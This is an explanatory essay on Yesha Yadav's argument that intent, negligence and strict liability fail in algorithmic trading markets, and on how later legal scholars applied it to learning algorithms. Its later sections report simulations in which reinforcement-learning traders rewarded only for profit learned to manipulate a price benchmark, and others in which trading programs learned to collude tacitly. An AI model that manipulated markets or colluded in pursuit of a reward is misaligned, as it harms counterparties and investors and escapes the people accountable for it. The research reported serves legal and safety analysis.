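# Yesha Yadav's work on trading algorithms and its use in debates on AI liability

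## What Yadav argued about intent, negligence and trading algorithms

Computer programs carry out most trading on American financial markets. When a program misfires, or its owner uses it to cheat, other people can lose large sums within minutes, and regulators and courts must decide who is liable. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2016 that the usual legal grounds for liability work badly in these markets. Yadav joined Vanderbilt in 2011 after working on financial regulation at the law firm Clifford Chance and then at the World Bank, according to a European Corporate Governance Institute biography. Legal scholars have since used Yadav's argument in a wider debate about liability for artificial intelligence.

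*The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yadav's article in the *Virginia Law Review*, sorts the rules of securities law by what a regulator has to prove: that the trader meant to deceive, that the trader was careless, or only that the harm or breach happened. Yadav argues that once programs do the trading, none of these standards reliably deters bad conduct or secures compensation for the damage. The article therefore proposes slowing trading down and making exchanges cover part of the losses.

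### High-speed trading and the three standards

Yadav writes about preset algorithms, which trade on their own by following instructions people wrote in advance. A simple one might buy 1,000 shares of a company as soon as the price touches $50. Real ones also collect data, estimate how their own orders will move the price, and stop trading when conditions turn bad. The fastest, used in high-frequency trading, place and cancel orders in thousandths or millionths of a second. They hold a share briefly, earn a small profit on the resale, and may do this tens of thousands of times a day. When Yadav wrote, high-frequency trading made up roughly 50 to 70 percent of US share volume. Ordinary investors benefit mainly because there is always someone to buy from or sell to. One study Yadav cites found that the gap between buying and selling prices fell by almost half after a large high-frequency firm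 arrived on an exchange.

Of the legal standards, intent is the hardest to prove. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against fraud and manipulation in securities trading, requires *scienter*, a guilty state of mind, which usually means an intent to deceive. (Yadav considered it unsettled whether recklessness is enough.)

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and economists of law usually judge what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a software check costs $20,000 and removes a one percent chance of a $5 million loss, an expected saving of $50,000. A firm that skips the check is negligent. If the check cost $100,000, skipping it would be reasonable, and the firm would owe nothing even if the loss happened. The most important negligence rule for trading algorithms is the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission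 (SEC) adopted in late 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous orders and limit other risks.

Strict liability holds a defendant liable no matter how careful it was. US securities law mostly reserves this standard for technical breaches, such as failing to file a required report.

### Intent

Yadav begins her discussion of intent by conceding that automation makes the old kinds of manipulation easier to prove. Manipulators in older markets could rely on hints and gestures, but a program leaves a record of every order. Investigators can also demand the code, where they may find the purpose written down.

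The standard example is spoofing, which means giving a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Traders at Trillium, a New York brokerage, placed large orders, waited for others to react, filled a real order at the better price and cancelled the large ones. They got better prices this way 46,000 times, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA fines Trillium Brokerage $1 million*. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, collected $2.3 million from the firm and eleven employees, as Barr (2010) reported in *Fast-trading firm hit with big fine*.

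The more famous case is that of Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, mostly in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. US prosecutors charged him in April 2015. By their account, he placed large sell orders that he never meant to fill, bought once the price had fallen, and then did the same in the other direction. These were still allegations when Yadav wrote, but Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing later in 2016. In January 2020 a Chicago judge gave him a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in a London jail, and he agreed to forfeit almost $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

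Both outcomes fit the concession, but neither is a strong test of Rule 10b-5. Yadav mentions Trillium as one of the few Rule 10b-5 actions that federal regulators had brought against algorithmic traders, but FINRA brought that case. The charges against Sarao were wire fraud, commodities fraud and spoofing.

The difficulty starts with programs that pursue a lawful strategy by disruptive means. Traders may lawfully stand ready to buy and sell, trade on news, or trade on small price differences between exchanges. But the profit goes to whoever is first in the queue, and an easy way to be first is to send out a huge batch of orders at slightly different prices and cancel the ones that don't match. By some estimates that Yadav cites, high-frequency traders cancel more than 90 percent of their orders. These short-lived orders make the market harder for everyone else to read. The firm that sent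 them can say, often truthfully, that it was only trying to trade efficiently, and where the practice is common, it is hard to call any one firm deceptive for using it. So regulators punish spoofing and mostly leave mass cancellation alone, which Yadav considers both unfair and ineffective.

Yadav illustrates deliberate disruption with Citadel Securities, whose program once sent Nasdaq some 65,000 orders for shares in Penn National Gaming in under a minute and cancelled every one. Citadel called its floods of orders a mistake, and Yadav reports that regulators accepted this while some commentators did not. If it was a mistake, the case is an awkward example of deliberate disruption, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell deliberate disruption from a mistake.

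On Yadav's reading, case law widens the gap. *SEC v. Masri* (2007) concerned heavy trading just before the market closes, which can push the closing price. Yadav reports that the court held a trader liable for manipulation only if manipulation is the *sole* intent, so also having a genuine investment purpose is a defence. Almost any queue-jumping program would escape liability under that test. Yadav attributes the ruling to the federal appeals court for New York but cites a trial court decision, which does not bind other courts. A later footnote in the article states the test more loosely, as an "overriding" bad intent. The federal appeals court in Washington requires only scienter, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which court hears the case.

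Yadav's argument is narrower than the slogan that algorithms have no intent. For Yadav, the intent that counts is the trader's, and it becomes punishable when the trader has written it into the program. The problem is that the law does not treat some of the instructions traders write as deceitful. Yadav treats two different situations as one. In the first, the trader knows that the program will interfere with other people's trading and accepts this as a consequence of a lawful strategy. In the second, the trader writes a general instruction to trade cheaply and never has the particular burst of orders in mind. The broader legal definition of manipulation that Yadav favours would cover the first trader but do little about the second.

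### What "unpredictable" means in the article

Yadav argues that traders who use algorithms know less about their trades because they have to program them in advance. A person cannot approve trades one by one when each takes a few millionths of a second. The programmer therefore has to guess, before the trading day, what the market and other firms' programs will do, and decide how the program should respond. Some of these guesses will be wrong however careful the programmer is. Yadav adds that firms cannot easily avoid the problem by using simple programs, which are predictable but earn little. More sophisticated programs can handle more situations, but they can also misinterpret them in more ways.

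The unpredictability comes from the market. The program follows the code its programmers wrote, but they could not know the situation in which it would act or how far the damage would spread.

Yadav cites sudden price jumps that nobody ordered as evidence, while granting that this evidence is anecdotal. One study counted 18,520 spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, each lasting about a second and a half. In February 2011 Apple's share price fell from $360 to $349 in four minutes for no obvious reason, briefly taking almost $10 billion off the company's value. In 2008 newswires picked up a six-year-old story about the bankruptcy of United Airlines, and the shares dropped from about $12 to $3. They closed that day at $10.92, so some people who sold during the fall lost money permanently.

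It is unclear how much of this is error in Yadav's sense. Yadav cites a possible explanation of the small crashes from the finance scholars Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault, which is that firms program their software to trade on news immediately and check it afterwards because they would lose the profit by waiting. If they are right, some of these "unavoidable" mistakes result from a choice about how much to check, which is the kind of choice a negligence standard is meant to judge.

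Yadav's article says little about learning algorithms, which find their own strategy from data or reward. She defines algorithms as preprogrammed instructions and keeps to that definition. A few footnotes mention machine-learning and neural-network methods for predicting prices. In note 156, she cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino on the possibility that programs with advanced artificial intelligence may behave in ways their traders did not intend, and on how to assign blame when they do. The main text does not address that question, so applying the article to learning algorithms extends its argument.

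### Negligence and contagion

Yadav objects to a standard of reasonable care, even though it would excuse careful people for any errors that no precaution could prevent. She argues that in these markets the size of the harm has little to do with the size of the fault, because one program's error can spread to other programs and markets that react to it, an effect known as contagion.

Yadav describes three ways that trouble can spread through markets. US regulation links competing exchanges into one national system, so a false price on one shows up on the others almost at once. Many firms also write similar programs, which respond to the same signal in the same way. Finally, high-frequency traders hold such small positions at any moment that they can leave at little cost when trading becomes unusual. Other traders then find nobody to deal with, prices fall further, and more firms leave. Yadav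 takes this last mechanism from the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, who call it a liquidity spiral.

The main example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value, and rebounded within minutes. People still disagree about what triggered it. In September 2010 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, blamed a mutual fund in Kansas that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts. In April 2015 the CFTC and the Justice Department pointed instead to Sarao, whose false orders allegedly amounted to about 29 percent of all E-mini sell orders that day. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin disputed that he could have been a proximate cause. His guilty plea did not settle the matter, and at his sentencing the Los Angeles Times wrote only that his trades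 "may have contributed" to the crash.

Yadav doesn't choose between the fund's sale and Sarao's spoofing as the explanation, because either way one seller's activity grew into a collapse. That is a fair point about contagion, but the fund's sale better supports the negligence argument because it was ordinary conduct with ruinous effects. Sarao's spoofing was a crime, and prosecutors pursued it on the basis of intent.

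Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, is the other recurring example, but a weaker one. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of orders. In 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies, and Knight lost over $460 million. In a shorter post under the same title, *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav cites Knight directly after claiming that even reasonable, low-level risks can cause large harms.

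The regulator's findings do not fit that description. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function, unused since 2003, remained on that server, and the new orders carried the flag that switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete, but had not retested the function, so it never stopped. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, Knight's engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. The SEC concluded that the firm's controls were not reasonably designed and that a simple written double-check could have prevented the incident.

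Knight's error was ordinary carelessness, and a negligence rule covered it. It had little to do with failing to foresee the market. The case supports Yadav's point about speed, because an error that a human trader might have noticed after a few orders led to four million trades. It gives less support to her point about uncompensated harm. Some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones, but the $460 million loss was Knight's own.

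Yadav thinks regulators cannot repair the standard by adjusting how much care they demand. If they are lenient, firms have little reason to check their programs and strong reason to trade aggressively on unverified news. If they are strict, small errors will still get through and spread. A strict standard would also produce more offenders than regulators have the resources to pursue, and firms that have spent heavily on precautions may take bigger risks to earn the money back. This last claim is the weakest, because money already spent on compliance does not make a gamble more attractive unless the expense has left the firm desperate. The point about enforcement is stronger, because the SEC needed more than fourteen months to make its case against Knight and reportedly managed it only after a whistleblower came forward.

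### Shared blame and unreadable data

Contagion also makes it hard to divide the blame. Negligence law can reduce what a defendant owes when others made the harm worse, and in a contagious market many trading programs do that. Yadav asks what those programs should have done instead, and uses an error at Goldman Sachs to show why the question is hard to answer. Goldman's software flooded the options exchanges with mistaken orders, and other firms kept trading against them at very favorable prices, even though volume was by some estimates hundreds of times the normal level.

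Yadav dates this incident to August 2012 and reports about 800,000 contracts. The SEC (2015) dates it to August 20, 2013, and reports about 1.5 million. A configuration error had turned about 16,000 provisional orders into live ones and priced them all at $1.

To hold the other firms partly responsible, a regulator would have to say what their programs should have done, and Yadav sees only two options. The programs could keep trading on bad information, which spreads it, or stop trading, which takes buyers and sellers out of the market when it most needs them, as happened in the Flash Crash. Because each crisis is different, it is also hard to fault a firm for not having programmed for a particular one.

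The exchanges used their rules for clearly erroneous trades to cancel or reprice many of Goldman's deals, so the firms on the other side gave up their gains without anyone having to decide whether they were at fault. Goldman lost $38 million when it might have lost $500 million, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). A rule about who bears the loss from a mistake can evidently resolve some cases that a theory of shared blame cannot, although Knight had to keep its trades a year earlier.

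Yadav also partly withdraws the opening concession about evidence. Regulators have far more data than they used to, but the volume is part of the problem. The market research firm Nanex processed over a trillion bytes for a single trading day in August 2011, four times its figure for 2010. Investigators can also read the same records differently, as the rival official accounts of the Flash Crash show. After a similar swing in US Treasury prices in October 2014, a joint government inquiry found no single cause. Firms understand their own programs and have no reason to explain them, so they can bargain a fraud charge down to a lesser one. The SEC settled its first Rule 10b-5 case against an algorithmic trader, Athena Capital Research, only in October 2014, five years after the trading in question.

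The help Sarao gave investigators after his arrest both supports this argument and limits it. He took them through videos of his own trading and showed them how to spot cheats in the order records, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. The government reprogrammed its detection software with what he taught them, and prosecutors went on to charge more than a dozen people with spoofing. The data had existed all along, but investigators needed an insider to show them how to read it. After that they could keep reading it, at least for this one kind of offence. Yadav accepts in a footnote that regulators can learn and that the cost of information is not fixed.

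### The objection from supervision rules

A securities lawyer might object that supervision rules already cover much of this conduct, and the cases in the article support that objection. Knight paid $12 million under the Market Access Rule and Goldman paid $7 million. Citadel's flood of orders led to an $800,000 penalty in June 2014 for breaches of the same rule and related supervision rules, according to a Nasdaq disciplinary document (2021).

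Yadav anticipates and largely accepts the objection that disruptive trading may well fall under a lighter form of liability, such as the Market Access Rule, and that regulators have arguably always enforced selectively to save money. But Yadav argues that if old-fashioned spoofing brings a fraud case and a newer tactic with similar effects brings a modest fine for poor supervision, a firm that wants to profit from disruption will choose the newer tactic.

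That is plausible, but Yadav names no firm that switched for this reason. It also supports only a narrower claim than the failure of liability in the article's title, namely that a penalty is too low, and legislators could raise it without rethinking liability. Yadav could instead have pointed out that the Market Access Rule concerns the quality of a firm's controls. A firm with excellent controls that deliberately floods an exchange, using a program that runs exactly as written, might therefore breach neither that rule nor, if *Masri* is right, Rule 10b-5.

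## How later scholars applied the intent argument to learning algorithms

Yadav's argument about intent assumes that somebody wrote down the trading strategy. An investigator who has a preset algorithm's code may find the strategy in it. A learning algorithm's code may contain no strategy, only a reward that the program learns to maximize by trial and error. Several legal scholars, some citing Yadav, have argued that this makes intent even harder to prove.

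### Programs that find their own strategy

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, illustrates the difference with two university admissions programs. The first multiplies each applicant's test score and grades by fixed numbers, adjusts for the difficulty of the school, and admits the top tenth. Anyone can read that rule. The second receives the same facts and the university's past decisions, and must learn its own method for choosing whom to admit. If it is a large neural network, that method lies in the connections among thousands of simple units, and no single unit holds a step of reasoning that a person could read.

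Bathaee then imagines a trading program whose goal is to maximize profit. Its creators may not know in advance whether it will do this by manipulating the market, and a court may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did. The program's goal is easy to discover, but knowing it does not help establish manipulation, because every trader has the same goal.

How much a program's opacity hinders an investigator depends on the program. Bathaee separates "strong" black boxes, which nobody can explain even afterwards, from "weak" ones, which an expert can probe for a rough ranking of the inputs that mattered. Some trading programs look like the weak kind. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), a simulation of markets full of learning traders, used SHAP, a standard technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, to check that each type of trader relied on the signals its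 reward implied. An investigator could do something similar and might find, say, that a program's buying depended heavily on how soon a reference price was due. That would help to show what the program was doing, but not whether anyone had intended it.

### Who cites Yadav, and for what

Bathaee's article draws only modestly on Yadav's, despite their similar titles. Bathaee cites Yadav in three footnotes when introducing high-speed trading, on why very fast programs must be preset (p. 1077), how they earn small profits many times a day (pp. 1065–66), and the spoofing at Trillium (p. 1069). All three footnotes concern older programs with hard-coded rules, in which Bathaee sees the "early cracks" in intent tests. Bathaee reports knowing of no earlier attempt to work through the problem in detail for AI itself.

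Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, rely on Yadav much more directly. They cite pages 1073–86 when they doubt that the present system of liability and enforcement suits algorithms, and pages 1074–75 when they say that a programmer's intent or recklessness is hard to prove. They also cite page 1075 for their conclusion that a law aimed at deliberate human wrongdoing may miss misconduct "done through, with, or by an algorithm". Yadav had covered misconduct through and with an algorithm, and Fletcher and Le add misconduct by one, just after describing programs whose coders cannot explain how the programs reach a result.

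Their next two footnotes cite Yadav's article for AI's ability to process huge amounts of data and recognize patterns in it. Neither makes clear that the article is about preset algorithms.

Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cites Yadav when introducing the problem. Rauterberg (2025) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that regulators and scholars have worried for years that manipulation law fits artificially intelligent trading programs badly. The footnote lists six works, and Yadav's is the first and the only one with page numbers, again 1073–86. Yadav also criticizes negligence on those pages, but Rauterberg does not take up that criticism. The omission matters because Rauterberg leans toward rules with lighter penalties and something close to a negligence standard, such as the one in the FAIRR Act, a 2023 Senate bill,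 and someone who accepts Yadav's criticism would expect that standard to fail too.

*The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, a 2021 draft by Rauterberg, the law professor Michael Barr, and the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, also cites Yadav. Rauterberg's footnote also includes *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a 2021 article by Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl. The citation shows that Rauterberg sees the two works as part of one debate, but it isn't evidence that Azzutti and his co-authors got their argument from Yadav.

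The law professor Tom Lin is sometimes grouped with these writers, but he mostly addresses a different problem. Lin (2017), in *The New Market Manipulation*, recommends stronger financial cybersecurity and simpler investment strategies. In a November 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he warned that AI lets "bad actors and rogue nations" manipulate markets cheaply. Such people have the intent the law requires, so the difficulty is catching them.

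### The benchmark experiment

Until recently, the idea that a program might learn to manipulate a market without being told to was a guess. Rauterberg and his colleagues at Michigan tested it in a simulated market. Records of real trades do not reveal the strategy behind them, and theoretical models leave out most of the mechanics of trading. A simulation can include those mechanics and let researchers see what each trader is doing.

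They studied benchmarks, which are prices or rates that other contracts refer to. For example, a company's owner might agree to sell a large block of shares to an acquirer at the closing price on a particular day. Contracts worth trillions of dollars depend on benchmarks that come from market trades, according to Rauterberg, and anyone who holds such a contract has a reason to try to move the benchmark.

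The simulated market is a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices, like the ones modern stock exchanges use. Background traders come to it with private reasons to buy or sell. In some versions there is also a market maker, an intermediary that stands ready to trade with the others. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. If the trades take place at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, in quantities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

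VWAP = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …).

Large trades count for more, so a trader who buys heavily at high prices pulls the average up.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) simulated a market in which one trader, the manipulator, also held a contract whose value depended on the volume-weighted average price. In this first version of the model, every trader, including the manipulator, followed a simple fixed rule called a "zero-intelligence" strategy. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) kept the background traders simple but added manipulators that learned by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network adjusts itself to earn more reward. The designers rewarded them only for their combined profit from the market and the contract.

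They trained programs by two methods. A deep Q-network chooses from a fixed set of actions. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in the current state of the market, and corrects the estimates as results come in. The other method, deep deterministic policy gradient, allows any action within a continuous range. One network, the actor, proposes an action, and a second, the critic, estimates its value. The actor then shifts toward actions that the critic rates more highly.

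With both methods, the programs traded heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark, and then more than made up the loss on the contract. Suppose a trader loses $40,000 on purchases that raise the average price by 10 cents, but also holds a contract that pays according to the average price of one million shares. The extra 10 cents adds $100,000 to the contract's payout, so the trader ends up $60,000 ahead. The purchases would increase the reward of a program rewarded for total profit, but not of one rewarded only for its market trades.

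Most of the manipulator's $40,000 loss goes to the other traders, who sell to it at better prices than they would otherwise have got. Rauterberg infers that they have little reason to report the manipulation unless they also hold a benchmark contract. The manipulation mainly hurts people on the other side of such contracts, who may never trade in that market.

In Rauterberg's summary, the traders' total surplus "in the market" rises because of the manipulator's losses. In the two technical abstracts, the traders' total surplus also rises, but their combined surplus from the market itself falls. The rise most likely comes from the contract. To continue the invented example, suppose the other traders gain only $30,000 of the $40,000, because some shares go to the manipulator when another buyer would have valued them more. The traders as a group are then $10,000 worse off in the market. The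 $100,000 from the contract makes them $90,000 better off overall, but only because this total leaves out the person who paid it. With that person included, everyone together has lost $10,000.

The abstracts report the same pattern for the 2019 model, in which no program learned. So the people on the other side of the contract lose the same money whether a person designed the scheme or a program found it. The legal case, however, is very different. Rauterberg says that a person who carried out such a scheme deliberately would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation, but the designers here had asked only for profit.

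### How far the simulation carries over to real markets

Rauterberg calls the problem "serious and imminent" and counts the two training methods as two distinct proofs that programs can learn to manipulate markets. The two methods show that the result isn't peculiar to one way of learning. But both programs trained in the same kind of artificial market, so anything unrealistic about that market could affect both results.

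The simulation's most obvious weakness is its background traders. Real traders who saw a buyer paying too much just before a benchmark was due might raise their prices or trade against it, which could make the scheme too expensive. Exchanges also watch for such manipulation, and a program whose reward included fines and suspensions might learn to do something else or to hide the manipulation better. A simulation also can't show how many firms let a learning program trade freely while rewarding it according to a benchmark. Rauterberg names no firm whose program has manipulated a benchmark this way. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge from an ordinary reward, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

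### Programs that learn to collude

Similar experiments have found that trading programs can learn to collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs have some information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on that information, the price soon reflects it and their profits shrink. If they all hold back, each earns more. The programs learned to hold back, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

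The programs learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In some conditions, a program learned to respond to a suspicious price movement with a burst of aggressive trading, which made it costly for rivals to trade aggressively themselves. In others, the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. They dropped aggressive strategies too soon when these happened to lose money early on, and all of them became cautious. The first pattern resembles a cartel enforcing its rules and the second a shared mistake, but both have a similar effect on prices and neither involves an agreement.

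Antitrust law has much the same trouble with agreement that manipulation law has with scienter. Companies may lawfully keep prices high by watching and matching one another, so long as they don't agree to do it. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* explains that the law tolerates this because it is hard to write a rule against it that would not also deter useful behavior, partly because companies often move in parallel for innocent reasons. The article argues that this justification does not hold for algorithms and that antitrust law can reach them. Schwartz (2026) is more doubtful about antitrust and would instead give the users of pricing algorithms a duty of care over how "gullible" their systems are. Both works are about pricing in general, so the parallel with securities law is only an analogy, but they raise the same choice between stretching the old offence to cover the program's conduct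 and asking whether its user was careful.

### Fletcher's case for judging harm

In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Gina-Gail Fletcher, who wrote the 2022 article with Le, argues that present law does little to deter people from manipulating markets through algorithms because they have little reason to expect punishment. An algorithm cannot legally form scienter, and the intent of the person behind it is close to impossible to establish except in the most egregious cases. Someone who wants to manipulate a market therefore has a reason to use an algorithm. Fletcher thinks forcing firms to disclose how their programs work would be of limited help, and proposes removing the scienter requirement and looking at the harm the algorithm did to the market.

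Fletcher had proposed a harm test before she wrote about AI. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, Fletcher (2018) discussed open-market manipulation, in which a trader moves the price with genuine trades and no false statements. Her test was whether the trades impede the market's efficiency and undermine its integrity. In November 2018 the CFTC lost such a case against the trader Don Wilson and his firm DRW. The court rejected the agency's intent-based theory because the agency had not also shown that the price was artificial or the market less efficient. In a post with the same title, Fletcher (2019) took the ruling as another sign that the agencies were wrong to rely on intent. A harm test would address both that case, where intent was not enough, and cases involving learning algorithms, where there may be no intent to prove.

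Fletcher's harm-based test has difficulties too, because any large trade moves the price and honest trades can do a lot of damage. If harm alone made a trade manipulative, the mutual fund that regulators first blamed for the Flash Crash would look guilty, so the test needs a way to distinguish manipulative trades from honest large ones. Her 2018 article requires damage to the market's integrity as well as its efficiency, which might provide that distinction, but a court would then have to define integrity without relying on the trader's intent.

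A regulator who looked only at the traders in the benchmark experiment might find most of them better off, so the test would also have to count the people whose contracts depend on the price.

### Inferring intent from design and deployment

A prosecutor might say that it is too early to give up on intent. People choose the reward, decide what the program may trade, and can switch it off, and courts routinely infer intent from choices like these. Michael Coscia, the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing, used preset programs. The evidence against him included testimony from the programmer he had hired, who said that Coscia wanted the orders to work as a decoy.

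A learning algorithm's reward is the nearest thing to that conversation, and it would sometimes be equally strong evidence of intent. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* describes traders that were meant to behave like manipulators and wash traders (people who trade with themselves to fake activity), and so were rewarded for turnover and for buying into rising prices. A firm that used the same rewards in live trading would have to explain why. But the Michigan programs learned to manipulate from a reward for profit, and no court could treat the wish for profit as evidence of fraud. An honest wish to make money might even be a defence under the strict reading of *Masri* that Yadav relied on.

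The firm's knowledge is more promising evidence of intent. If its staff see in the daily reports that the program buys heavily at a loss whenever a benchmark is due, understand why, and leave it running, they have adopted the strategy even though they didn't invent it. In ordinary tort law, knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as intending it, but manipulation law can require more. Bathaee quotes a commodities decision that required a "conscious object of influencing prices" and held that knowing one's actions might affect the market was not enough. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, the federal appeals courts have generally accepted recklessness, although the Supreme Court has not decided whether it is enough.

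Fletcher and Le describe a 2011 case in which the SEC charged three investment advisers with fraud for willfully concealing an error in their investment model. The error had disabled one of the model's risk controls and cost investors $217 million. The SEC did not have to show that the model or its programmer meant to lose the money. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff overlooked the emailed warnings, and the SEC treated that as a failure of controls. An overlooked warning is evidence of carelessness, but proving fraud takes further evidence, such as a cover-up or a decision to carry on despite the warning.

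This gives firms a reason not to look too closely at what their programs are doing. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need evidence that the firm suspected something and chose not to find out. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When a program only helps a person decide, the person's intent should still matter most. When it trades by itself, liability should be easier to establish and should depend on how transparent the program is, what limits its users placed on it and how closely they watched it. For autonomous programs, that comes close to replacing intent with a duty to supervise. Fletcher and Le go further than Bathaee for people who design or supervise trading algorithms, whom FINRA already requires to register and pass an exam. They would hold these people responsible for the algorithm's failings even without deliberate misconduct.

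The benchmark experiment may make recklessness easier to prove. Before it, a firm could say that nobody expected a program to learn manipulation from a reward for profit. That defense is now harder to make, at least for a firm that gives a learning program a large benchmark contract, lets it trade the underlying shares without limits and rewards it for the combined profit. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at the firm knew of the risk.

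## Strict liability and the responsibility gap

Under strict liability, a prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty mind, and a regulator would not have to argue about what care was reasonable. Tort law already uses this standard for activities that can do great harm, such as blasting. Yadav acknowledges these advantages but thinks strict liability would work badly for firms that trade by algorithm.

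### Yadav's objections

Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy maker. The toy maker may expect 5 percent of its toys to be defective. It can keep track of where the toys go, use past accidents to estimate what the defects will cost, and set money aside. Yadav argues that a trading firm can do none of this reliably. Its programs will make some mistakes no matter how careful the firm is, and the damage depends on how other programs react. She concludes that strict liability would give only "a false sense of security".

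But the toy maker can budget for breakages by knowing the rate, without knowing which toys will break. Yadav's objection therefore holds only if trading firms can't estimate how often errors happen or what they cost. That is doubtful for small errors, given the thousands of brief price spikes and crashes she cites. It is more plausible for disasters like the Flash Crash, because there have been so few.

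Economists usually treat unavoidable errors as a reason for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing for these errors, so it can ignore them when deciding how much to trade or whether to use a complicated program. Strict liability would make it take their cost into account. Some firms might then return to simpler programs, which Yadav regards as impractical because they earn little. But if complicated programs earn more only because other people bear some of their costs, firms ought to use them less.

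Yadav next objects that an error can spread so far that no single firm could pay for the damage. Strict liability would then leave victims uncompensated, and it might also encourage firms to gamble. If even a minor mistake could bankrupt a firm, she asks, "why not go for broke?" But she says firms would gamble only from time to time, to avoid detection, and cautious ones might keep to simple strategies.

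### What happens when a firm cannot pay

An invented example shows where the incentive to gamble comes from. A firm can run either a simple program that earns $1 million a year, with a 1 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm to others, or a complex one that earns $2 million, with a 5 percent chance of the same harm. The table gives the firm's average yearly result after damages.

| Program | Firm pays for all the harm | Firm can lose only $5 million |
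|---|---|---|
| Simple | $1m − $0.5m = $0.5m | $1m − $0.05m = $0.95m |
| Complex | $2m − $2.5m = −$0.5m | $2m − $0.25m = $1.75m |

A firm that had to pay in full would choose the simple program, while a firm with only $5 million to lose would choose the complex one. Neither firm could predict when either program would fail, so the cap on payment accounts for the different choices. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, in which liability does not fully deter people who cannot pay for the harm they cause.

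In the example, a firm with more than $25 million at stake would already prefer the simple program. A rule requiring firms to hold that much capital would lead them to choose it, although victims of a $50 million accident would still recover only half their losses.

Compulsory insurance could cover the $45 million that the firm can't pay. If the insurer charged exactly what it expected to lose, the premium would be $0.45 million for the simple program and $2.25 million for the complex one, and the firm's results would return to those in the first column. The insurance would have to be compulsory because either program is more profitable without it.

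The insurer would also have to tell the two programs apart. If it charged $1 million for either, the complex program would still come out $0.8 million ahead, as it does without insurance. Yadav's point about unpredictability is somewhat persuasive here, because if nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk, insurance will pay the victims but won't discourage the riskier program.

### Making exchanges pay

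Yadav's own remedy is to make exchanges contribute when a trader's disruption can be traced to them and the trader cannot pay for all of the damage. Exchanges see trouble before public regulators do, know their traders' past behavior, and can halt trading. They also earn fees from the fast traders they supervise, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Yadav hopes that liability would outweigh that incentive.

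Yadav criticizes all the usual standards of liability but still has to choose one for exchanges. A fraud standard would cover only exchanges that were deceptive or grossly reckless. Under a negligence standard, victims could recover nothing from an exchange that had been reasonably careful, even if the trader had run out of money. Yadav therefore leans toward strict liability, though she admits that it seems to conflict with her own argument.

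An exchange can limit the damage from an error it didn't foresee by stopping trading when prices start to move abnormally, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. An exchange also sees the mistakes of many firms, so it may be able to estimate a yearly failure rate, much as the toy maker does. The law is a larger obstacle, because American courts have generally given exchanges immunity from private damages suits over how they regulate trading. The proposal would therefore probably need legislation.

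Exchanges might not be able to pay for a large crash either, and an error on one can cause damage on another. Yadav therefore proposes a shared "market disruption fund". Injured investors would claim against the fund, which would try to recover the money from the trader. Because all the exchanges would contribute, she expects them to press one another to supervise better. She accepts that the exchanges would raise their fees and that investors would pay part of the cost.

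Sharing the cost also weakens each exchange's reason to be careful. Yadav (2019), in *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*, counts 14 American exchanges. If they split the $45 million shortfall equally, each would pay about $3.2 million, including the exchange that had kept all the fees from the dangerous program. Charging exchanges with worse records more would reduce the problem.

The 2019 article is about this kind of incentive. Besides the exchanges, Yadav counts about 40 "dark pools", lightly regulated venues where people trade away from the exchanges. An exchange that disciplines a trader may lose the trader's business to a competitor. It must also gather information from many other venues to understand what the trader is doing. It keeps what it earns from winning business but shares the risk of losses with its rivals. Yadav again proposes liability, but for dark pools as well as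 exchanges.

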